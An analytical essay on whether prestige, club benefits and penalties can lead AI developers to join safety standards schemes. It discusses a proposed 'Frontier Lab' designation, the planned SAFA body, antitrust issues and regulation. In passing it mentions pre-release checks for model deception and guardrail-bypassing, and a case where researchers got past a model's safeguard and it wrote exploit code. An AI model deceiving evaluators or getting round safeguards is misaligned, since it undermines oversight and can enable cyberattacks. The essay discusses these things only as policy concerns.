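# Prestige and recognition as incentives for AI developers to join safety standards processes

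## How recognition could lead a company to accept safety standards

A prestige incentive is a reason to act that comes from public recognition rather than from a payment, a permission or the threat of a penalty. Examples include medals, quality marks, membership of a respected association and places in a published ranking. Governments and trade associations use them to influence companies where laws are weak or absent. They have done so most often in environmental protection, and much of the theory comes from that field.

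The idea has also entered the debate over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for such models and wrote that designation as a "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, uses "safety standard" to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough for the most capable systems. Evidence that recognition leads companies to join a standards scheme would not show that it changes their behavior, because a company may join and carry on as before.

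### Six kinds of recognition

Labels such as "certified", "designated" and "committed" differ in who gives them and what a company must do to get them, though people often use them loosely.

| Kind | Who confers it | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | An authority, such as a regulator or a standards body | The company meets a stated threshold, whether or not it asked for the label |
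| Certification | A certifier or auditor | Someone has checked that the company meets a standard of conduct |
| Membership | An association | The company applies and accepts the rules, and usually pays fees |
| Pledge | The company itself, by signing a public promise | Only the signature; checks may or may not follow |
| Award | A jury or sponsor | The giver judges past conduct worthy, often without fixed criteria |
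| Published grade | An outside assessor | The assessor applies its own criteria, with or without the company's help |

Only certification requires someone to check a company's conduct against a fixed standard before the company gets the label. A designation can depend on size or technical capability, in which case it shows that a company is important but not whether it is careful. Designations and published grades can also be issued without the company's consent, so the company chooses only whether to cooperate with the issuer.

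### Recognition with nothing else attached

Recognition alone can change what people do, at least in small matters. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested this on the German-language Wikipedia. Volunteers there tend to write under pseudonyms, so an award brings them neither money nor a better job. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts from the pool of new contributors, then drew 150 names at random from the roughly 370 who remained. The winners, who were not told that they had been chosen at random, received the "Edelweiss with Star", a small digital graphic on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list.

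The experiment covered 4,007 newcomers, of whom 1,617 received the award. In the following month, 42% of recipients edited again, compared with 35% of the others. Counting only edits to articles, the figures were 36% and 32%. Recipients also did more of the dull work of coordination, with 19% writing on discussion pages, compared with 13% of the others. The gap in overall activity narrowed to three percentage points after the first quarter, remained statistically significant for four quarters, and then faded. Gallus asks for replication before anyone draws strong conclusions, and notes that earlier experiments with informal tokens on Wikipedia had mixed results. Some productive editors became less likely to stay after receiving a token.

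The finding does not transfer easily to companies. Editors received the Edelweiss unexpectedly, for work they had already done, whereas a developer considering a safety standard knows the reward in advance and must take on costs to get it. An editor who keeps contributing gives up some free time but does not risk falling behind a competitor, as a developer might. Gallus suggests, as one explanation, that the award led newcomers to see themselves as members of the community. A company's employees may feel something similar, but its board answers to shareholders, and recognition matters to the board largely because of what other people do in response.

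### Whose regard is worth something

Customers can pay more for safe products, or take their business elsewhere if a company's products are unsafe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) start from the usual economics of product safety, in which buyers reward companies for making safe products if they prefer those products and can recognise them. They doubt that this works well for AI. Most customers cannot evaluate a complex machine learning model, just as passengers cannot evaluate aviation software. If customers had good reason to trust a label, they would not need to evaluate the model themselves.

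A respected safety label would plausibly help a company hire people whose skills may be scarce. Askell and colleagues point out that early access to research talent can give a company a lasting lead, and that employees at technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of what they build. They do not measure how much a safety label would help with hiring.

Investors can provide capital to companies that meet a higher standard, and insurers can lower their premiums. Brundage lists both among the possible sources of demand for AI standards, along with the purchasing requirements of companies and governments. Governments can also ease regulatory burdens. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave members of its Performance Track programme a low priority for routine inspections and lighter reporting duties.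 Strictly speaking, such rewards are club benefits, which only members of a scheme receive, rather than prestige.

Rival laboratories have less obvious reason to recognize a developer's safety work, since they gain when a competitor does badly. But a developer that slows down to test its models has an interest in knowing whether the others are doing the same. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, include this among the questions that verifiable claims should answer, and expect that good answers would reduce the pressure to cut corners. In return, a rival can show restraint of its own and perhaps share research.

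### The joining condition

The decision to join comes down to a comparison. A company that looks only to its own interest joins when

*R* + *B* + *A* > *C* + *D*

where *R* is the value of recognition, *B* the club benefits, *A* the penalties that the company avoids by joining, *C* the cost of compliance and *D* the cost of delay. Companies may also care about safety for its own sake. Askell and colleagues think that many do, and treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case.

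For an AI developer, *C* includes testing, data curation, research into social effects and lost income from products it decides not to build. *D* depends on how much being first matters. An early entrant can lock in customers and secure scarce staff or hardware, but late entrants can learn from its research and sometimes do better, so *D* may be small. *D* also depends on whether other developers wait. A developer that waits alone bears the whole cost, but none of the leading developers loses its place if they all wait for the same tests.

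*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models the last point formally. Two developers race for a prize. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large compared with the income along the way, and the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), both developers would do better if both were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads because developers imitate more successful ones. If unsafe developers move twice as fast as safe ones, this range is 50% to about 83%.

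Incentives can help inside that band. In several scenarios, rewards kept development safe and made it faster, whereas punishment could also suppress useful innovation. Developers in the model reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up development, so the result is better evidence for club benefits than for prestige. A disaster in the model ruins only the developer that took the risk, which is a large omission if the public would suffer too.

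### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on checking whether developers meet a standard. Two developers are considering the same safety standard. Recognition is worth $40 million to each if the public believes that label holders meet the standard, and club benefits are worth another $10 million. The careful developer already does most of the required testing, so compliance would cost it $20 million, plus $10 million from delay. The careless developer would have to spend $60 million building a testing programme from nothing and would lose $30 million by postponing a launch.

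Suppose first that an auditor checks every applicant. Either developer would gain 50 from joining, but the careful one would pay 30 and the careless one 90, so only the careful one joins. The label is valuable because it distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

Without the auditor, the careless developer can sign, spend $1 million on documents and change nothing else. As long as the public trusts the label, it gains a net $49 million, so both developers sign. In time, customers and officials notice that the label does not distinguish the two companies, and the $40 million benefit that depended on their trust disappears. The remaining $10 million in club benefits does not cover the careful developer's $30 million in costs. If the label was its only reason for the extra work, it will stop doing that work but continue to produce the documents.

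Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme with weak checks attracts the companies that most need its good name. Researchers have reported evidence of this in Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Symbolic compliance means adopting a standard's label or paperwork without changing conduct. In AI, critics of company ethics principles speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues say this accusation arises because the principles are not binding and outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows them.

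The EPA's 33/50 programme of the 1990s shows how easy a sponsor can make symbolic compliance. Companies promised to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. According to Coglianese and Nash, a manager needed only to write a short letter, and every company received the same certificate of appreciation, signed by the head of the agency. The EPA could not quantify the pledges of up to 40% of the companies, and it did not check whether individual companies kept their promises. National releases of the chemicals did fall by 55% between 1988 and 1995. But more than a quarter of the fall came before the programme began, and a separate ban covered one of the main chemicals, so the overall fall is weak evidence of the effect of joining.

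Legal compulsion adds a term to the joining condition that does not depend on what others think of the developer. In the example of the two developers, with the auditor back in place, a law might now oblige both to meet the standard. If inspectors catch a developer in breach with a probability *p* of 25% and fine it an amount *F* of $200 million, the expected penalty *A* is *p* × *F*, or $50 million. The careless developer now compares 40 + 10 + 50 = 100 with its costs of 90, and complies. Neither the fine nor the recognition would have been enough alone. If inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the expected penalty would drop to $20 million, and the careless developer would not comply because its total of 70 would be less than its costs.

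The effect of the fine depends on who is subject to it. If there is no auditor and no general law, and the same fine applies only to signatories that break their promise, the careless developer would gain 49 by signing but face an expected penalty of 50, so it declines to sign. The label then distinguishes careful developers from careless ones again, but the careless developer remains as unconstrained as before.

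### Voluntary programmes as clubs

The most developed theory of such schemes treats them as clubs, which economists define as groups whose members share a benefit they can withhold from others. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski apply this theory to programmes in which companies promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. Members share the programme's reputation, which earns them goodwill from regulators, suppliers and customers. In exchange, they bear the cost of providing something everyone enjoys, such as cleaner air. A company decides first whether to join, and then whether to follow the rules.

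To work, a programme must require conduct that outsiders value, or they will offer no goodwill. It must also be able to catch and punish members that don't comply, for instance through outside audits with published findings. Members tend to gain more goodwill when the sponsor is credible, the rules are strict and outsiders helped write them. A body that AI developers set up among themselves would therefore tend to earn them less goodwill than one that outsiders helped design, even if its tests were equally strict.

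Prakash and Potoski tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that dates from 1996 and that nearly 50,000 facilities in 118 countries had adopted when they wrote. They estimate that American facilities that joined spent less time in breach of government regulations and released less toxic pollution, on average, than they otherwise would have. Companies with middling records were the most likely to join. The joining condition suggests why, since a leader already has a good reputation and so has less to gain, while a laggard faces high costs. This pattern is tolerable for ordinary pollution, because most companies are in the middle, but it is more worrying where one laggard could do most of the damage.

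### When outsiders do not know the standard

*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) drops the assumption, made so far in this section, that the public knows what a label requires. A buyer who sees an unfamiliar label has to guess both how good the product is and how hard the label was to get. If the product has a poor reputation, she may conclude that the label's standard is low. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he did not want to join a club that would accept him as a member.

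In their simplest case, the quality of a product and the standard behind the label can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A buyer who knows nothing else expects 1/2 for both. If she sees the label, she learns that quality is at least as high as the standard, so she now expects a quality of 2/3 and a standard of 1/3. Her opinion of the product has risen, but her opinion of the label has fallen. For a product without the label, she expects a quality of 1/3, so the label raises her estimate by 1/3. If she had known the standard, her estimates with and without the label would have averaged 3/4 and 1/4 across all possible standards, a difference of 1/2. Not knowing the standard therefore reduces the value of recognition by a third, and some companies that would have paid for a well-understood label will not pay for this one.

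The loss is greatest for companies with bad reputations. A distrusted developer that has reformed has the most need to show it, but will have the hardest time doing so with an unfamiliar label. Companies with middling reputations gain the most, which fits what Prakash and Potoski found for ISO 14001.

Adding more labels makes each one less informative when buyers cannot tell strict labels from lax ones, because a label then shows only that its holder met the easiest standard available. In the simple case, the buyer's estimate for a labelled product falls from 2/3 to 7/12 with four labels, and with very many it returns to the starting estimate of 1/2. Companies of good standing may still feel obliged to pay for a label at that point because not having one would look bad, even though buyers learn nothing from it. Early adopters also affect how valuable a label is to later ones, since respected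 companies improve its reputation and disreputable ones damage it. A new scheme therefore has reason to recruit companies of recognised quality first.

Harbaugh and colleagues intend the model for consumer markets. Confusion about what a standard involves should be worse among the general public than among business buyers, who have strong reasons to find out. A bank or a ministry buying AI services, for example, may well do so. The model also takes quality as fixed, so it explains who seeks a label and what others infer from it, but not whether the label makes anyone more careful. As remedies, Harbaugh and colleagues suggest making labelling compulsory or investing in one label until everybody expects to see it.

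### Exclusivity against coverage

The worked example kept the value of recognition at $40 million even when both developers held the label. This assumption was generous, because a distinction is valuable partly because others don't have it. Gallus makes the same point about awards, which lose their value unless givers use them sparingly. If recognition became worthless once both developers held the label, the fine in the example would have to exceed $320 million, at the same rate of detection, to keep the careless developer compliant.

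Sponsors of voluntary programmes have faced this conflict. Performance Track offered more than ISO 14001 did, with broadly similar requirements, and the EPA promoted it hard. After nearly eight years it had about 500 facilities, roughly a tenth of the American membership of ISO 14001. The 33/50 programme, which required almost nothing, signed up about 1,300 participants after the EPA invited some 8,000 companies. Coglianese and Nash attribute Performance Track's low membership to politics. They argue that an agency that relaxes its rules for selected companies attracts critics, so it sets demanding entry conditions, and the benefits are then seldom large enough to make up for them. They conclude that voluntary government programmes can have high growth or high standards, but not both.

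The effect of leaving some companies out depends on the type of harm. If half the factories in a region join a pollution programme and comply with it, the region gets roughly half the benefit of full participation. Safety standards for frontier models are partly meant to prevent accidents and misuse that a single developer could bring about, so participation by half the developers may provide much less than half the protection. A selective label is also likely to leave out the companies that worry its sponsors most.

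A designation based on capability, as in Hassabis's proposal, could be exclusive and still cover every frontier developer, because few companies can build frontier models. But the prestige would then come from technical strength, so a careless developer could gain as much of it as a careful one unless an authority attached duties to the designation and checked that holders fulfilled them.

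## The "Frontier Lab" designation proposed in 2026

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis attaches few duties to the designation at first and a much stricter one later. He published the essay on 14 July 2026, while chief executive of Google DeepMind. In August he handed over the daily running of the laboratory, and Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* gives his new titles as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His own laboratory would presumably qualify under any threshold he has in mind, so he has an interest in the label's value.

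He writes that companies and countries are competing so hard that progress at the frontier is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. He therefore wants the United States to create a standards body that tests the most capable models before their release, and he hopes other countries will later agree on shared standards that build on its work.

### How the scheme would work

The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard scored tests for models, and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and the organisation that had it would become a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis does not name the benchmarks or suggest any scores. The body would revise them regularly as models improve.

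It would then encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards (documents that give a model's technical details), maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and spend enough on safety and security research. Hassabis mentions no penalty for a lab that ignores this advice.

Frontier Labs would also voluntarily share their models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a laboratory that shared its model two days before launch would still satisfy the wording. Reviewers would measure the model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields. If the model can carry out long tasks on its own, they might also look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass its safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests.

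At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the laboratories. Later it would write them alone and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making the model any safer.

The voluntary stage would end once the body had shown that its protocol was "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis writes that this requirement "could quickly follow", but he does not say who would decide that the protocol was ready, or how. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the situation were serious enough.

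Hassabis models the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The AI industry would provide most of the funding. The body would need a large sum because it would compete with AI companies for researchers and need computing power for large-scale tests. Under the essay's proposal, the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis added that independent members would hold the majority and that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026.

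Hassabis mentions prestige in one sentence of the essay, where he writes that the designation "would carry significant prestige". He also writes that any organisation could earn it by building a model that meets the benchmarks. He told Axios that it would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", which the reporters summed up as "Being tested means you matter." The interview suggests that the prestige comes from undergoing the test, which would give a laboratory a reason to accept a review. The essay offers no such reason, because there a laboratory earns the label by building a capable model.

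### What the label rewards

The essay's wording makes capability the only condition for the label. A laboratory does not have to share a model, follow the recommended practices or pass the assessment to qualify, so during the voluntary stage it could refuse every review and still be a Frontier Lab.

Recognition then drops out of the joining condition. A developer that takes part gets *R* + *B* + *A* and pays *C* + *D*, while a developer that refuses gets *R* anyway. The *R* on each side cancels, and the developer takes part only if

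*B* + *A* > *C* + *D*

The designation may carry real prestige, but that prestige gives developers a reason to build a more capable model and does not affect whether they should submit one.

The body would need a way to know when a model had reached the thresholds. If the benchmarks were public, it could use the developer's published scores or test the model once it went on sale. If they were secret, it might need the developer's help. But a company that sells its models could provide this help after release, which would be too late for the review that Hassabis wants.

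The obvious fix is to withhold the label until the body has reviewed a model. The earlier example, which used invented numbers, illustrates what this would change. Recognition was worth $40 million to each developer and club benefits were worth $10 million, while meeting the standard cost the careful developer $30 million and the careless one $90 million. Suppose that handing over its model and waiting costs the careful developer $15 million, and fixing the faults that reviewers find costs it another $15 million. For the careless developer, handover and waiting cost $35 million and fixes cost $55 million. Only developers that take part receive club benefits, and no law applies.

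| Condition for the label | Gain from taking part ($ million) | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 10 | Stays out, since a review costs 15 | Stays out, since a review costs 35 |
| Capability and a review, whatever the result | 50 | Submits its model | Submits its model |
| Capability and a passed review | 50 | Submits its model and fixes it for 30 | Stays out, since passing would cost 90 |

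If any review is enough to earn the label, both developers submit their models and officials learn what the models can do, but neither developer gains prestige by fixing a fault. If the label requires a pass, the careful developer has a reason to fix its model, but the careless one stays away and no outsider examines its work. Recognition would have to be worth more than $80 million, twice the assumed figure, to persuade the careless developer to take part. The body could reduce this conflict by giving the label for any review and publishing the findings, so that customers could judge the faults themselves. Hassabis does not say whether the body would publish them.

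The legal requirement in his later stage would give the careless developer a financial reason to comply even if the label were worth nothing. If the developer expects to earn $500 million in the American market, it will spend $90 million to stay there.

Withholding the label would also hurt the best-known laboratories less than the example suggests. Customers and job applicants already know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build leading models, and they can look up benchmark scores. The label would tell them more about a developer close to the threshold, much as Harbaugh and colleagues found that companies with middling reputations gain the most from an unfamiliar label. A famous laboratory would lose from not having the label only once the public understood "Frontier Lab" to mean "a laboratory that lets outsiders check its models".

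If the thresholds rise with the abilities of the best models, a developer that stopped for six months to repair its safeguards might lose its status while less cautious rivals kept theirs. The body could let laboratories keep the status for a fixed period, or freeze the thresholds during a slowdown that it had coordinated. The essay does not discuss either option.

### Objections and replies

Recognition for crossing a capability threshold gives a developer just below it another reason to hurry. Hassabis could reply that one more honour would hardly change developers' pace, because the customers and investment that a leading model brings are already far larger incentives. That reply is convincing for the largest companies, but less so for a newer developer, which might use an American body's recognition to win over investors or a government ministry. The body could avoid the problem by using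 capability only to decide which developers it covers, and recognising only those that meet its safety standards.

Attaching duties to the designation could also give developers a reason to avoid it. Some large financial firms and online platforms have fought designations that imposed obligations. Once a Frontier Lab had to pass a test before selling in the United States, a developer near the threshold for designation might prefer to score slightly below it.

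Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

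Hassabis's proposal exempts models below the thresholds, including those of startups and universities, and gives open-source developers seats on the board, though the essay does not say how many. The exemption is valuable to small companies, but a startup loses it once its model is good enough to compete with the leaders, and the cost of a review is harder to bear for a company with little revenue. The industry would supply most of the money, and the Frontier Labs would help write the first tests. An independent majority on the board would be a stronger protection than either the exemption or the open-source seats, provided that the companies did not choose its members.

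Chinese developers have less to gain from the label. Hassabis says the framework could apply to frontier models from any country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how a body based in the United States would compel companies such as DeepSeek or Zhipu AI to submit theirs. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, released his company's latest model as open source. He argues that security comes from broad access to AI, so he is unlikely to want a certificate from a body based on the opposite view.

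Market access might persuade some of them, since a Chinese company that wants American customers would have a reason to take the test once passing became a condition of sale. This incentive works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and run them. The body could perhaps stop American cloud companies from offering such a model, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Recognition could matter more to open-weight developers than to others, because a company that gives its product away depends heavily on its reputation. But such a company can get much of that recognition from public rankings, without handing over its model weeks in advance.

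Moving thresholds could also let dangerous open-source models escape review. Hassabis warned in the Axios interview that within 18 months open-source models might have today's dangerous cyber capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear ones, beyond the control of any government. The frontier will have advanced by then, and if the thresholds have moved with it, these models could count as non-frontier just when they have become dangerous. A fixed threshold for each dangerous capability would cover them, but it would also cover more developers each year.

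### The regulatory threat as a rival explanation

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Prestige may be one reason for their support, but judging by the events of the previous weeks, they also seem to have feared what the government might do without such a body.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to frontier models before wider release. Compliance was voluntary, and an earlier draft had allowed much more time for review, according to Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. By early July, officials were negotiating with the companies over voluntary standards, including benchmarks, timetables and who could use new models in the United States and abroad.

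The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further and placed Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Those laws were designed mainly for physical goods. TechCentral traces the order to Amazon researchers who had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that its rivals' less capable models could do the same, but it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide overnight. It then spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure for doing so.

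According to Axios, OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and agreed to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly the week before Hassabis's essay, after further negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. OpenAI had in effect accepted a pre-release review even though it had no label to gain.

The timing suggests that the regulatory threat explains the companies' support better than prestige does. Hassabis called the June crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". It was a large and recent example of *A* in the joining condition, the penalties that a developer might avoid by joining. The supporters' published comments do not mention prestige either. Satya Nadella of Microsoft wanted to encourage innovation while avoiding "any one model drop that breaks the world", and Elon Musk of xAI called the framework a good starting point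 for discussion.

The threat does not explain everything. Hassabis probably had the idea before the June order, because he had spent months briefing officials and other laboratory leaders before he published. Some of the leaders may also want outside testing of dangerous systems, as they say they do. Praising an essay does not commit a company to anything, so the endorsements are weak evidence that any of the companies would have joined.

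The body would not have removed the danger that made it attractive, because the government would keep its export-control powers and could use them against a model that had passed every test. After the June order, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that such orders had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that became inconvenient. A good test result might help a developer by making an order harder to justify, but it could not rule one out.

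### An agency with power to block models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed a stricter arrangement in June. He wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, with legal power to block an unsafe model from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum under American leadership, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

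These plans rely on different parts of the joining condition. Hassabis offers recognition first and adds a legal requirement later, while Amodei starts with the legal requirement. Altman's forum depends mostly on club benefits, because outsiders would lose access to something members have.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gives a reason to doubt the voluntary stage. He argues that comparable international bodies on banking and money laundering worked because countries or banks that ignored them faced real consequences. TechCentral quotes him as saying that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard."

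On 30 November, Amodei set out a more detailed position in a second essay on slowing development, summarised in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. He also suggested a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training as well as releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

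Amodei's plan is clearly the better design for covering developers that don't want to be covered. A laboratory that doesn't care about prestige can ignore a voluntary review, but it can't lawfully ignore an agency with the power to block its product. However, the plan needs an act of Congress, and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would overwhelm the makers of many small custom models. Hassabis's exemption would answer much of this complaint. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small and downloadable models carry risks of their own.

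A government that can block models can also misuse that power, and some would take the June order as a warning against Amodei's agency. The order can equally be used to argue for a statute, because the Commerce Department already had the means to take two models off the market and did so without published tests or an agreed procedure. A law could provide both, along with a right of appeal.

Any agency would also need far more money than the government now spends on this work. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. This helps explain why Hassabis turned to the industry for funds.

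### From a White House draft to SAFA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began holding working-group meetings on a standards body in July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). They initially wanted a body with federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a partnership between government and industry.

The draft then stalled. A Chinese-language article by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports only that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The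 accounts are compatible, but they rest largely on anonymous sources, so it is uncertain how much the two executives' objections mattered.

The White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government took further action. Altman said in September that the leading laboratories would have to create a safety standards body even without government support. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

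Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Their tentative name for the body was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 lists its planned functions:

- support for outside testing of models before their release
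- rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- guidance on how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accreditation of independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests, but the group had not decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

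Membership was just as unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The planners expected the first round to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, who could be covered later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear whether a developer could refuse. Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The published accounts do not mention a "Frontier Lab" label.

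SAFA therefore keeps much of the technical work in Hassabis's proposal but lacks the legal requirement that was to follow his voluntary stage and bind everyone. Under his plan, a developer might have joined early to influence rules it would later have to obey. SAFA is a private body and cannot promise such rules, so it depends more on recognition, though Prakash and Potoski's work suggests that companies earn less goodwill from a scheme without credible outsiders.

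The organisers may have seen the problem, since their list of possible leaders included several people with reputations of their own, such as Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The group had not yet approached some of the people on the list.

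Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a safety association, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with it doubted that another body would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry. The Forum shares some of SAFA's aims, so the companies would need to explain what SAFA could make them do that the Forum could not.

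SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. By then, the companies had other commitments under a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Its signatories promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

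The prospect of binding rules remained after the White House draft stalled. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, and that a member of Congress had published a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. The laboratories' continued interest after the stall is therefore weak evidence that they had motives other than the threat of regulation.

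Royal prestige did bring several of the companies together. On 4 December, King Charles launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace before executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Hassabis was the best-known technology figure to back them, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Nvidia sent an executive even though Huang had opposed new federal oversight. But the principles were not meant to shape future regulation, and attending the reception required the executives to give up very little.

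### The antitrust question

Competition law restricts agreements among rivals, and a standards body consists largely of such agreements. The slowdown Hassabis mentions would be the most sensitive of them. A federal authority would have supervised it in his design, but under SAFA the companies would have to agree on it without federal supervision.

Amodei acknowledged the difficulty in September, when he called for slower development and said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued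 that regulation would keep new competitors out, and that an exemption would then let the remaining companies cooperate.

Others doubted that the companies needed a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the three laboratories could discuss safety without one. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that, according to antitrust experts, existing legal doctrines allow rivals to coordinate against catastrophic risks. Several of these experts pointed to an earlier official statement that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Shared tests and incident reports seem to fit these doctrines more easily than an agreement to delay products.

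That difference soon mattered. By early October someone had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, which describes the case, suggests that the September accord might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted, because its signatories are to meet regularly to set standards. But when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

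The antitrust risk probably grows with the label's prestige. If a safety label brings in customers, a company without one loses sales, and it will have a stronger complaint if its competitors decided who could have the label. Hassabis's designation would be much easier to defend than membership controlled by the three founders, because any organisation could earn it by meeting published thresholds and most of the board would be independent.

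### The Open Secure AI Alliance

SAFA would also compete for attention with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which began on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. Adobe and Cloudflare were among the founders, and BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa were members by early August. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by then.

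Its first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would let organisations confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected and identify recurring failures. Nvidia led the drafting with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat. The plan overlaps with SAFA's intended rules on incident reporting, so a developer could have two systems to choose from.

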